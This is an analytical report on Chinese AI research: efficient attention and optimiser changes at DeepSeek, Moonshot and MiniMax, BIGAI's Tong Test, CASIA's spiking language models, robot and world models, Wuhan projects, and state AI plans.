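DeepSeek's V3.2 selects relevant tokens individually, while V4 compresses the text before it searches. Half of V4's layers merge every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become about 250,000 entries, and the model attends to the 1,024 most relevant. The other layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves about 8,000 entries, few enough for the model to attend to them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

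DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation V3.2 needs for each new token and 10 per cent of the cache, even though V4-Pro runs a third more parameters. V4-Pro gets visibly worse at finding details in texts longer than 128,000 tokens, though DeepSeek says it remains strong at a million compared with other leading models. DeepSeek kept many tested parts to reduce risk, which it says made the architecture "relatively complex", and it plans to simplify the design.

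Sparse attention saves computation during pretraining. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, without it for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, and trained V4-Pro without it for somewhat longer. DeepSeek then introduced sparse attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens and kept it for the rest of pretraining. Sparse attention also saves computation afterwards, when a model writes long chains of reasoning during reinforcement learning or works through a large body of code for a user, so a lab can do more of both with the same chips.

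### Keeping a running summary

Linear attention avoids comparing each token with every earlier one. In Lightning Attention, the form MiniMax adopted, the model keeps a single square table of numbers as its cache, as *Every Attention Matters* (2025) explains. The model adds the product of each token's key and value to the table, and older contributions fade at a fixed rate. It then uses the table instead of the earlier text to process the next token. Because the table never grows, the millionth token takes no more computation than the thousandth.

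A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so these models tend to be bad at recalling particular facts from it. Most developers therefore mix linear layers with full-attention layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 small models trained with different kinds and proportions of linear attention. The mixture barely affected how well the models predicted text in general, but their recall improved as the share of full attention rose, particularly once there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for big models.

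Moonshot used almost exactly that ratio in its biggest model, K3, which has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's linear form of attention, and 24 layers of full attention, according to Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists a full-attention layer roughly every fourth layer, which lets the model look up exact details at regular points.

The speed gains on long texts are large. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi Linear, took 1.84 milliseconds to write each token after a million tokens of text, against 11.48 milliseconds for a model with DeepSeek's older form of full attention. Linear attention also cut the cache by 75 to 90 per cent. The paper argues for linear attention and reports these figures second-hand. They describe the most favourable case, since the advantage shrinks as texts get shorter.

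K3's design also made it harder to reuse earlier computation. Users of coding tools send the same long files to a model again and again, so a server normally stores the cache for the repeated part. Moonshot says that Kimi Delta Attention causes problems for the usual method and that it had to write new software to store the cache. With that software, more than 90 per cent of the input to Moonshot's service in coding work is already stored, and Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal input price for that part.

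*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* argues that such designs matter more than size. Its central prediction is that leading models will keep a minority of layers with full access to the text, whatever else changes. K3 fits that prediction, since about a quarter of its layers have full access. But Moonshot built K3 from one of its earlier designs by keeping the same mixture of layers and multiplying the total number of parameters by 58. It would have had no reason to add parameters if access to the text had been enough.

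### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax has changed its attention design twice. Its Text-01 and M1 models, both from 2025, combined Lightning Attention with some full attention. The M1 paper's title gives the purpose as "Scaling Test-Time Compute Efficiently". According to systems-analysis.ru, M1 had 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active, and its developers estimated that renting the chips for the whole reinforcement learning run would have cost $534,700. The run used 512 H800s for about three weeks. In autumn 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in all 62 layers.

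In late October 2025, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun writes that the hybrid design had seemed to have no drawbacks because it matched full attention on all the tests developers then used. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at problems that need several steps of reasoning across a text. MiniMax built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun could not be sure that the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or that the hybrid had no other weaknesses.

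He thinks evaluation is the greatest obstacle, because harder tasks take more runs to tell a real difference from chance. He finds it ironic that research meant to save compute uses so much of it. By the rule of thumb, each complete run in the sparse attention trial took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the total for V3's pretraining. That is a lot for a test of a single component, and it supports Epoch AI's point that labs use most of their compute on experiments.

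Sun also describes practical problems with linear attention. It is much more sensitive to rounding errors, which caused serious difficulties in M1's reinforcement learning, and it often leaves chips idle while data loads from memory. In theory it needs less compute than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens, but the saving was hard to achieve because software for full attention is much more mature. MiniMax also tried converting a trained full-attention model so that some of its attention covered only recent tokens, but the model's performance dropped noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun thinks this happened because a model learns early in training to fetch information from anywhere in a text, and later training can hardly undo this.

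Sun's post said that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention, but some readers took it as proof that the approach had failed. tscholak (2025), whose own team was betting on hybrid designs, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not claimed this. Eight months after the post, Sun co-authored *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. The new method suits his diagnosis because its index can choose blocks from anywhere in the text, so a model converted late in training can still fetch distant information. MiniMax now uses the method in its M3 model.

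Sun asks whether anyone with infinite compute would bother with linear or sparse attention, and concludes that work on efficient attention is, for practical purposes, "a race to save compute". He adds that a developer who believes in scaling laws would look elsewhere for a way to learn more from each token. MiniMax was choosing the cheapest way to a good large model both when it went back to full attention and when it dropped it again. It had not lost faith in large models or found a different kind of AI.

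### Learning more from each token

AdamW, the usual optimiser, sets the size of the adjustment separately for each parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together. A correction to a matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength, written as $M = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, with the strengths in $\Sigma$. Muon replaces the correction with roughly $UV^{\mathsf T}$, which gives every direction the same strength. If the original strengths were 100, 1 and 0.01, the first direction would otherwise have dominated the step and the model would hardly have learned from the third. DeepSeek's version computes this approximation with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

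Moonshot adapted Muon to large models by adding weight decay, as in AdamW, and adjusting how far each parameter moves, according to *MuonAll* (2025). It then used this version to train Moonlight, a model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Training Moonlight took about 1.0 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb, and Kimi K2, the next big model that Moonshot trained with Muon, took about 30 times as many.

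The Muon optimizer saves data as well as computation, though Yang Zhilin's claim that it doubles what a model learns per token is based on Moonshot's own figure. In Moonshot's tests, Muon did no better than AdamW at fine-tuning an already pretrained model, so the gain seems to come in pretraining.

Scaling Muon up took further work. In early 2025, *Dion* (2025) considered a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3. Others had estimated Muon's extra computation at 0.5 per cent of the run, but they assumed that no two chips repeated the same work, and the existing software made them repeat a good deal. Muon also made attention scores grow without limit in some runs. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot responded by clipping the queries and keys, and K2 then trained without any jumps in the loss. DeepSeek instead rescales the queries and keys inside V4's attention step. For K3,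 Moonshot has changed Muon again so that it treats each attention head separately.

Residual connections let each layer add its result to a stream of numbers that runs through the whole network, so that information and corrections can pass through dozens of layers intact. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several, four in V4, and let the model learn how to mix them after each layer. According to DeepSeek's paper *mHC* (2025), this improves performance substantially but makes training severely unstable. If each of V4-Pro's 61 layers made the signal 10 per cent stronger, the signal would end up more than 300 times as strong as it began.

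DeepSeek's fix is to restrict how the streams can mix. No number in the mixing table can be negative, and every row and column must add up to one. Suppose two streams have values 10 and 2, and each keeps 0.7 of itself and takes 0.3 of the other. They become 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. Such a table cannot amplify the signal, however many layers use it. DeepSeek makes the learned table fit the rule by rescaling its rows and columns in turn, 20 times.

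Better connections between layers should get more out of a model of a given size, but they do not directly save computation and they add memory traffic. It is hard to say how much they contribute to V4, because DeepSeek changed the attention, the optimiser, the residual connections and the data all at once and compares the finished models. Their purpose is more clearly to help models scale. DeepSeek describes the number of streams as a further dimension along which to scale a model, and complains that instability in ordinary hyper-connections "hinders the scaling". Moonshot has also changed these connections, so that each layer in K3 can draw selectively on earlier layers' results instead of receiving the sum of them all.

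### What the labs did with the savings

A lab that adopts all five changes still pretrains a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on trillions of tokens. Spiking language models, which change the basic unit of the network, are harder to classify, but none of the leading labs has built its main models that way.

The labs' stated aims also suggest that the new architectures are meant to support scaling rather than replace it. DeepSeek says that V4's efficient attention makes "further test-time scaling more feasible", which means spending more computation on each answer. Lai and colleagues want to extend sparse attention to reinforcement learning and to agents, where long texts are the main use of computation. Moonshot calls its new attention and residual connections the backbone of a model "designed to scale well beyond the trillion-parameter regime". DeepSeek also hopes that processing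 long texts efficiently will be a foundation for online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. This comes closest to an exception, but online learning would still be an addition to a large model.

DeepSeek published V4 in two sizes, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the new design and of scale. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than V3's. It still beats V3.2, which has nearly three times as many active parameters, on most of DeepSeek's tests. It does worse on some, including the programming test BigCodeBench, where it scored 56.8 to V3.2's 63.9. Part of the efficiency gain comes from better data.

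V4-Pro has nearly the same design and data as Flash but used almost four times the compute. The extra compute helped most with factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the new design alone raised the score only from 28.3 for V3.2 to 30.1 for Flash, while the larger Pro scored 55.2. On programming and language tests, Pro's lead over Flash was mostly a few points. DeepSeek evidently thought the gains were worth the expense, since it could have stopped at Flash.

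Moonshot also used its savings to build a larger model, and K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. MiniMax instead made its model smaller when it moved from M1 to M2. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which only 9.8 billion are active. M2 was a cheaper model for coding and agents, and its small active size must have made full attention easier to use. A company can therefore use efficiency to lower its prices, but that is also far from looking for a new route to general AI.

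Better architecture alone is unlikely to make up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot claims an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold in a year between K2 and K3. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about two and a half years to close the gap if the rival made no improvements, but American labs are improving their methods too.

### Similar work in America and Europe

Most of these ideas did not begin in China, and Western developers use them too. Google researchers developed large mixtures of experts years before DeepSeek existed, and the French company Mistral released an open one, Mixtral, in December 2023. Lai and colleagues trace linear attention to a 2020 paper by Katharopoulos and others, most of them at the Swiss institute Idiap, and built their own sparse attention software on FlashAttention, an American program.

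Nvidia has built models that combine several of the same changes. Its Nemotron-Nano-V3 is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It uses both attention and Mamba, an American alternative to attention that also keeps a running summary. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on this model and on a larger one. This independently supports Moonshot's choice of Muon, though the runs were about a sixtieth the size of K2's.

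Chinese and American labs borrow techniques from each other. For V4, DeepSeek took two from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. One lets an attention head ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant, and the other caps extreme values in the expert layers. Sun advises readers interested in restricting attention to recent tokens to look at gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's CWM, especially how well they handle long texts.

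OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of parameters, the attention method or the number of training tokens of their flagship models, so outsiders don't know how the strongest American models are designed. Anthropic, for example, may use better sparse attention than DeepSeek's, or none at all. The American models whose designs are public are mostly smaller ones, such as Gemma and Nemotron, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the designs of their largest models. Chinese labs therefore look more inventive than their rivals partly because they describe their inventions.

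Without published American figures to compare with V4's 27 per cent or K3's factor of 2.5, no one can show that Chinese labs lead in efficiency, or that American labs simply buy more chips and leave architecture alone. Prices are a poor substitute, since K3 may cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol either because Moonshot runs it more cheaply or because OpenAI takes a larger profit.

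## What the brain-inspired, embodied and small-data programmes have produced

The leading labs' new architectures all depend on a large pretrained model, so any Chinese rival to scaling would have to come from elsewhere. The candidates are BIGAI's small-data agent, CASIA's spiking networks, and the world models and robots that BAAI and some platform companies are developing. To count as a rival, a programme would have to match a large model on an important task without being built from one. None has yet been shown to do this, because those that match large models are built from them and the others have few comparable results.

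### BIGAI's value-driven agent

Zhu Songchun wants an agent that works out for itself what needs doing, without waiting for a prompt as a language model does, and he thinks it needs values in order to choose. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper Zhu co-wrote, distinguishes these values from value in reinforcement learning, which means the reward an agent can expect from its current situation as it pursues a goal. A value in Zhu's sense is a standing preference, such as a liking for tidiness or cooperation, that holds whatever the agent is doing. An agent that prefers tidiness and sees a messy table will give itself the job of clearing it. Cause and effect limit how an agent can reach its goal. In the paper's example, a monkey's hunger gives it the goal of getting bananas, but it can't jump two metres, so it climbs the tree.

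Developers could write such values into the agent by hand or let it learn them from people's reactions. Peng and colleagues arrange the values in five levels, from survival up to the good of the group, and want a separate system to restrain the agent.

The Tong Test, named after the first character of 通用, "general", looks for five features in an agent. It should handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, share human values, understand causes, and have a real or simulated body. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of conditions on the agent's surroundings:

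$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1,\dots,k \,\}$$

Here $s$ is a state of the simulated world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, such as the distance between two objects, and $t_i$ is the value that feature must have. "The desk is tidy" covers every state in which the books are on the shelf and the cups are in the kitchen, regardless of where the cat is. A simulator can produce endless new tasks by changing the conditions.

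BIGAI's own agent is Tongtong, a virtual little girl. According to the Beijing government (2024), Tongtong behaves like a child of three or four when assessed on the Tong Test platform. Zhu says it understands people's intentions as well as their words, and offers help when they are busy. China Daily reports that BIGAI trained Tongtong with its own operating system, TongOS 2.0, and its own programming language, TongPL 2.0.

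BIGAI built the agent, its software and the test, so the age of three or four is the institute's assessment of its own work. That age also doesn't show how much data Tongtong learned from, and the case for "small data, big task" depends on that amount.

### Large models in a simulated home

Peng Yujia, the Peking University psychologist who led the Tong Test paper, has since tried the method on other people's models with a new team that again included Zhu. To establish what children can do, 彭, 何 and colleagues (2026), in *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (彭 is Peng), first asked 343 parents of children aged three to six to rate 124 behaviours from −2 ("cannot do it at all") to 2 ("can do it completely"). One question was whether the child would warn a parent who was carrying a pile of books towards a puddle. The scores rose with age, but the age band accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation,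 probably because some behaviours are much harder than others at any age. The scale is therefore a coarse way to tell a four-year-old's ability from a five-year-old's.

The team then built a home in a video-game engine and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao each control a child in it. Each model received an instruction, the child's view of the room, a written description of the objects there and a list of possible actions, and replied with a sequence of actions. The test had eight tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to ten points per attempt.

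Six-year-olds averaged above 50 out of 100 on every task. Some of the models also passed 50 at packing a suitcase. They scored around 30 at working out what buttons do, tidying a desk, choosing a present and sorting objects, and lower still at building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and cleaning a room. GPT-4o scored highest of the models on five of the eight tasks.

The gap is large, but several choices make it hard to interpret. The children did not do the tasks themselves. Their scores came from their parents' answers, while researchers marked the models by hand, and 彭 and colleagues admit that both methods need checking. They also left out behaviours that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten, recalling facts and doing sums, because these do not reveal a machine's stage of development. That is defensible, but it favours the children. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and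 were not trained for the tasks, and much better ones have appeared since.

BIGAI's agent, Tongtong, did not take part, so it cannot be compared with a large model on BIGAI's own tasks, although the institute had everything it needed to run the comparison. *TongSIM* (2025) introduces the institute's larger simulator, which has 115 indoor scenes and stretches of city. The agents tested there use reinforcement learning or multimodal language models. They do well at particular tasks but badly at long plans, spatial reasoning and social norms.

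Zhu's programme is the clearest attempt in China to replace scaling. These experiments are evidence of what large models cannot do, but they leave open whether small data can do it. 彭 and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent built from a large model needs further design and development before it can handle a home, which would add to scaling rather than replace it.

### How a spiking neuron works

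A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number, such as 0.37, every time the network runs. A spiking neuron passes on either a signal or nothing. It keeps a running total of its inputs, called the membrane potential, which leaks away a little at each step. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total drops. In the form that CASIA's researchers start from,

$$v_{t+1} = \lambda v_t - V_{\text{th}}\, s_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_t \ge V_{\text{th}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

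where $v_t$ is the total at step $t$, $x_t$ the input, $V_{\text{th}}$ the threshold, $\lambda$ the share that survives the leak, and $s_t$ the spike. Suppose the threshold is 1, nine-tenths of the total survives each step and every input is 0.6. The total is 0.6 after the first step, so the neuron stays silent. After the second it is 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, and the neuron fires. The total then falls to 0.63, climbs to 1.16, and the neuron fires again. A stronger input would make it fire more often.

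This can save energy in two ways. A neuron that receives no spikes has nothing to compute. When a spike arrives, its value is 1, so the receiving neuron adds the strength of the connection without multiplying. Ordinary AI chips cannot make full use of either saving because they work to a fixed clock, so the full savings require neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a spike arrives.

Spiking networks are harder to train. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the result, and an all-or-nothing spike makes that calculation useless. Researchers can substitute a smooth curve for the spike during training, train an ordinary network and convert it afterwards, or use learning rules from biology. The best-known of these rules, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens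 it if the sending neuron fires just after.

### Zeng Yi's platform

*BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes Zeng Yi's platform, a free software kit that offers all three kinds of training. The kit has five neuron models, from a simple adder to the detailed equations physiologists use, and networks for 28 areas of the mammalian brain. Users can combine these into systems that perceive, decide, reason, control movement or recognise other agents.

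A decision-making network with several brain areas learned the video game Flappy Bird in what Zeng and colleagues call a human-like way, and can also steer drones. Another network enabled robots to pass a version of the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. Other networks compose music in different styles or draw conclusions from a diagram of causes and effects. In a simulation of the prefrontal cortex, the team replaced models of rodent neurons with models of human ones without changing the wiring, and the network remembered images better.

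Zeng's platform is a full replacement for large pretrained models, since its systems don't depend on one. But each system does a single job at a small scale, and large models have not been competing at those jobs. The work is closer to neuroscience than to a general-purpose product. Zeng and colleagues wrote that some earlier spiking platforms with biological learning rules fell well short of ordinary deep networks, and their own platform had not yet been shown to close the gap on hard tasks.

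In their 2022 survey, Hannas and colleagues separate three uses of the term "brain-inspired". Some researchers run accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes on a computer. Others write ordinary algorithms and point out that these resemble something the brain does. The rest call any AI brain-inspired because intelligence first arose in brains. Zeng's simulations of brain areas belong to the first group, while CASIA's best-known spiking system shares much with the second.

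### SpikingBrain

In 2025 another CASIA team, which the institute's director, Xu Bo, helped to supervise, released two language models with spiking neurons. They matter to the claim that China has other routes to general AI because they are evaluated on the same tests as other language models. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) say in *SpikingBrain* that their models need less than 2 per cent of the data that training from scratch would take.

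The team built its models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It kept the trained parameters, replaced the attention with forms that need less computation and trained the model on about 150 billion more tokens. Alibaba had already trained it on 18 trillion. By the rule of thumb for training compute, CASIA used about 6 × 10²¹ operations and Alibaba about 8 × 10²³, so Alibaba did more than 99 per cent of the computation behind the finished 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger SpikingBrain, with 76 billion parameters, the team made 16 copies of many of the 7-billion-parameter model's feed-forward networks to serve as experts. Only about 12 billion parameters run for each token.

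A second version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), followed in April 2026. The team converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with just 14 billion extra training tokens. The table compares each model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, with that of the model it came from.

| SpikingBrain model | Starting model | Added pretraining tokens (billions) | Chips | MMLU | Starting model's MMLU |
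|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | about 150 | MetaX C550 | 65.8 | 74.2 |
| 76B (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | about 160 | MetaX C550 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| 2.0-5B (2026) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 14 | Nvidia A100 | 69.0 | 72.5 |

Every conversion lost some knowledge. The 2026 model scored 65.9 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, against 62.1 for the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has had no instruction training. But it scored only 50.9 at retrieving information from long texts, against 62.3 for the Qwen model. The gap was widest on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 22 and SpikingBrain solved 7. SpikingBrain solved 13 after the team trained it to imitate the Qwen model's answers. Pan and colleagues blame a shortage of equally difficult training problems, which is plausible, but they tried to fix this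 with more distillation from the large model.

The scores for 2025 in the table also come from versions that do not spike. The team ran them with ordinary numbers and tested the spiking scheme separately, where it cost another one to two points on average. To make the scheme work in a language model, the researchers simplified the neuron a great deal. They removed the leak, and set the threshold from the average size of the incoming signals. During training, the neuron's whole history collapses into one calculation:

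$$s = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{V_{\text{th}}}\right)$$

This divides a signal by a scale and rounds it to a whole number. Engineers elsewhere call this quantisation, and Alibaba and Moonshot also use it to make their models cheaper to run. The spikes appear only if the whole number is expanded into a train of signals on a suitable chip. Pan and colleagues now describe spiking as one of two "quantization paths"; the other is for Nvidia chips.

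The researchers had a good reason for these changes, since realistic neurons make training unstable and are poorly suited to the processors that train large models. But as the CASIA team moved towards useful language models, it removed features of the neuron and kept Alibaba's parameters, which weakens the hope that copying the brain will lead away from scaling.

Most of the measured speed comes from attention that needs less computation, not from spikes. With a million tokens of text, the 7B model began its answer 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B, but the test ran on Nvidia H100 chips, which cannot benefit from silent neurons. The new version uses a sparse attention method that Moonshot published. The energy savings from spikes are still estimates. Pan and colleagues calculate that, on ideal hardware, an operation would take 85 per cent less energy than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. For version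 2.0, the team simulated a chip that used 46.5 per cent less power than an 8-bit design at the same speed.

The one clear achievement of the 2025 SpikingBrain project is in hardware. Its training ran for more than two weeks without interruption on hundreds of processors from the Chinese company MetaX. The processors reached 23.4 per cent of their theoretical speed, against 25.8 per cent for Nvidia's A800 in the same arrangement. This matters because China is short of Nvidia chips and wants to train large models on its own hardware. SpikingBrain is work on efficiency, and would go beyond that only if the team trained a spiking model from the beginning and it performed competitively.

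### Robots and world models

Most new robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which are built around a large pretrained model. Robots could still offer an alternative to language models, since they learn from acting as well as from text. Google DeepMind set the pattern for these controllers with RT-2 in 2023. Developers begin with a model already trained on images and text, which reads the robot's camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". RT-2 divides each part of a movement, such as the distance the hand travels to the left, into 256 steps and gives each step a token, so the model produces movements the same way it produces words. Many later designs attach a smaller network that turns the large model's internal state into a smooth stretch of motion. Developers then train both kinds of system on recordings of people operating the robot.

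ByteDance's GR-3, from July 2025, is of the later kind. It has about 4 billion parameters and is built around a Qwen model from Alibaba that handles images and text. ByteDance tested it on a real two-armed wheeled robot. When the robot had to pick up objects that were not in its training data, it succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time. People wearing virtual-reality headsets then demonstrated how to handle each object ten times, and after training on these demonstrations the robot succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

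GR-3 does what Zhu asks for in the sense that it learns from only ten demonstrations. It can do so because Qwen had already been trained on an enormous number of pictures and sentences. If small-data learning usually depends on such training, large models help achieve Zhu's goal rather than hinder it.

World models seem a better candidate for a replacement, because a system could in principle learn how the world behaves from video without any text. BAAI's Emu3.5, from October 2025, still learns partly from text. It predicts the next token, as a language model does, but most of its training tokens come from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. BAAI also relied on scale, as language model developers do, training the 34-billion-parameter model on more than 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took at least 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 60 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining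 compute.

BAAI and CASIA researchers, with others, also used the previous Emu model to control a robot arm. Their system, UniVLA, first learned to predict what would happen next in videos of robots, and then learned to act. It succeeded in 95.5 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl to a given place, against 85.5 per cent for a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The researchers found that learning to predict helped most with long tasks. This is good evidence that adding a world model helps.

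Success rates on LIBERO are limited evidence of how robots would perform in homes, because the robot trains on demonstrations of the same tasks it is tested on, and everything happens in a simulator. In October 2025 researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere made modest changes to the tests, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position. The success rates of models of this type fell from about 95 per cent to below 30. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests suggested that the models often ignored the instructions altogether and repeated memorised routines.

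These Chinese robot systems and world models therefore either add to existing large models or are a new kind of large model. Their weakness is poor generalisation, and ByteDance and BAAI are responding with larger pretrained core models and more data.

### What exists in Wuhan

CSET's May 2025 report treats two projects in Wuhan as an alternative route to general AI. CASIA and Huawei supply AI to the city's industry, and a Peking University institute, whose chief scientist is Zhu, is building a "large-scale social simulator" to help officials govern. Hannas and colleagues think both systems will become more intelligent by learning from the people and firms that use them. The report does not clearly separate what was already working from what its Chinese sources promised.

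| Part | Working, according to CSET's sources | Projected, planned or hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An AI centre with 400 petaflops in September 2024 | 30,000 petaflops across the city in 2025 |
| Research staff | Wuhan AI Research, a CASIA-led institute, since December 2021 | A team of 200 |
| Large model | Zidong Taichu, now in version 3.0 | General AI through "large models in the cloud" |
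| Services to industry | About 300 companies served by September 2024 | AI that becomes general by learning from this use |
| Social simulator | Version 1.0 by October 2024 | Forecasts for running megacities, then use across China |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 can reach about 2,000 petaflops at the precision usual in AI training. If Wuhan measures its AI centre the same way, the centre has about a fifth of that capacity, which is ordinary for a public computing centre but small for one meant to be the birthplace of general AI. The projection for the whole city also looked ambitious, since the newspaper article it came from gave Hubei province's total capacity as just over 10,000 petaflops in December 2024.

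Zidong Taichu fits poorly with the idea of an alternative to scaling, because it is a large pretrained model that takes several kinds of input. CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan AI Research developed it together and claim that it has 100 billion parameters. Hannas and colleagues say that CASIA's goal of an "evolvable" system for open and complex environments separates it from Western models, which they describe as learning from static data. CSET gives no measurement of Zidong Taichu improving through use, and a system that did so would still be a large model with an added capability.

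The social simulator is more plausibly new. Wu Zhiqiang, who runs the Peking University institute with Zhu, says it differs fundamentally from language models because it simulates physical and social systems instead of predicting the next token. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, a laboratory head at BIGAI, described a virtual society of millions of people, with software agents that have their own values. Zhu says the simulator will warn officials of problems and monitor crowd movements.

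These are the developers' descriptions, and the report includes no test of whether the simulator predicted anything correctly. Tracking crowds and testing policies on a virtual city could be useful to a government, or alarming to its citizens, without bringing general AI any closer. CSET also cites AgentSociety, a Tsinghua simulator from February 2025, as a sign that the Wuhan project is expanding nationwide. AgentSociety has more than 10,000 simulated people, and a large language model generates the actions of each one.

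### Whether the usual tests measure the wrong thing

Zhu's group objects to judging AI by ordinary benchmarks. Peng and colleagues say that these benchmarks set highly specific problems, and that doing well on them does not bring AI closer to being general. They add that no fixed list of tasks could be long enough, because if 100 tasks do not make a system general, 101 will not either. 彭 and colleagues complain that developers tune their models to climb the rankings, and that the models then fail in open situations. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) also argues for testing AI in a simulated world that keeps changing, with an unlimited supply of tasks that each need several abilities.

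This answer doesn't work for SpikingBrain, because its developers chose MMLU and similar tests themselves to show how much of Qwen's ability had survived the conversion. It applies better to Zeng Yi's platform and BIGAI's agent, because a good score on a knowledge test is poor evidence that a machine can look after a child or clear up after dinner. The fall in robots' success rates when a camera moves also supports the complaint about tuning.

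But BIGAI's experiment did not meet the standard either. It had eight tasks, each with an instruction, so it could not show whether an agent sets its own tasks or copes with an endless variety of them. The argument about 101 tasks would also mean that no examination, however long, could show that a person was generally intelligent. In practice, though, people judge by a varied sample, and a varied sample of household jobs would be enough to judge Tongtong.

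Using a child as the measure is also open to question. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", called the test "fairly reasonable" in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but he thinks no single test can settle whether a system is generally intelligent. The Tong Test suits an AI that is meant to resemble people. A model that can finish long programming jobs but cannot do a jigsaw can't sensibly be matched to a child's age, though a government or company might still want it.

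BIGAI could most usefully publish Tongtong's score on the same eight tasks alongside a current large model's, with the amount of data each learned from. If Tongtong did as well with a thousandth of the data, Zhu would have the first strong evidence that his approach could replace scaling.

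## What state plans ask for and where the money goes

China's national and city plans have repeatedly named brain-inspired and embodied AI. They have also backed large models and the computing power behind them, usually at greater length. Spending favours large models much more heavily than the plans do, because most of the money that outsiders can trace comes from companies and pays for chips and data centres. Thin results from the brain-inspired, embodied and small-data programmes do not prove that China has neglected them, since governments sometimes fund research for decades before it works.

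### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists "major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous intelligence, hybrid intelligence, swarm intelligence" among the goals for 2030. Hybrid intelligence combines people with machines, and swarm intelligence comes from many agents or people working on a problem together. This list supports the view that China planned for several routes from the start.

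The plan gives at least as much weight to data. Big data intelligence comes first in its list of fields where China was to make important progress by 2020. It also comes first in the list of hard problems for basic research, ahead of unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled examples). The plan calls for "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core" that would turn data into knowledge and knowledge into decisions. The drafters can hardly have had today's language models in mind, but their description fits those models better than it fits a spiking network.

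The State Council also left the choice of technical approach to companies, and kept planning, policy support, security and regulation for the government. Its numerical targets all concern the size of the industry, so China could meet them without any advance in brain-inspired computing. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

### Beijing's measures of May 2023

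Heide notes that general AI remained marginal in official documents for almost six years after that, until the spring of 2023. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to develop it. Beijing Municipality's official English summary (2023) starts with three items on computing power and three on training data. Under items 7 to 10, on large models, the city was to support better algorithms, parallel training (which spreads one model over many chips), tools for cleaning data, public tests, and software that helps models run on AI chips.

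Only item 11 concerns other routes to general AI. The city commits there to "pursue new paths" and names "general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence, and brain-inspired intelligence".

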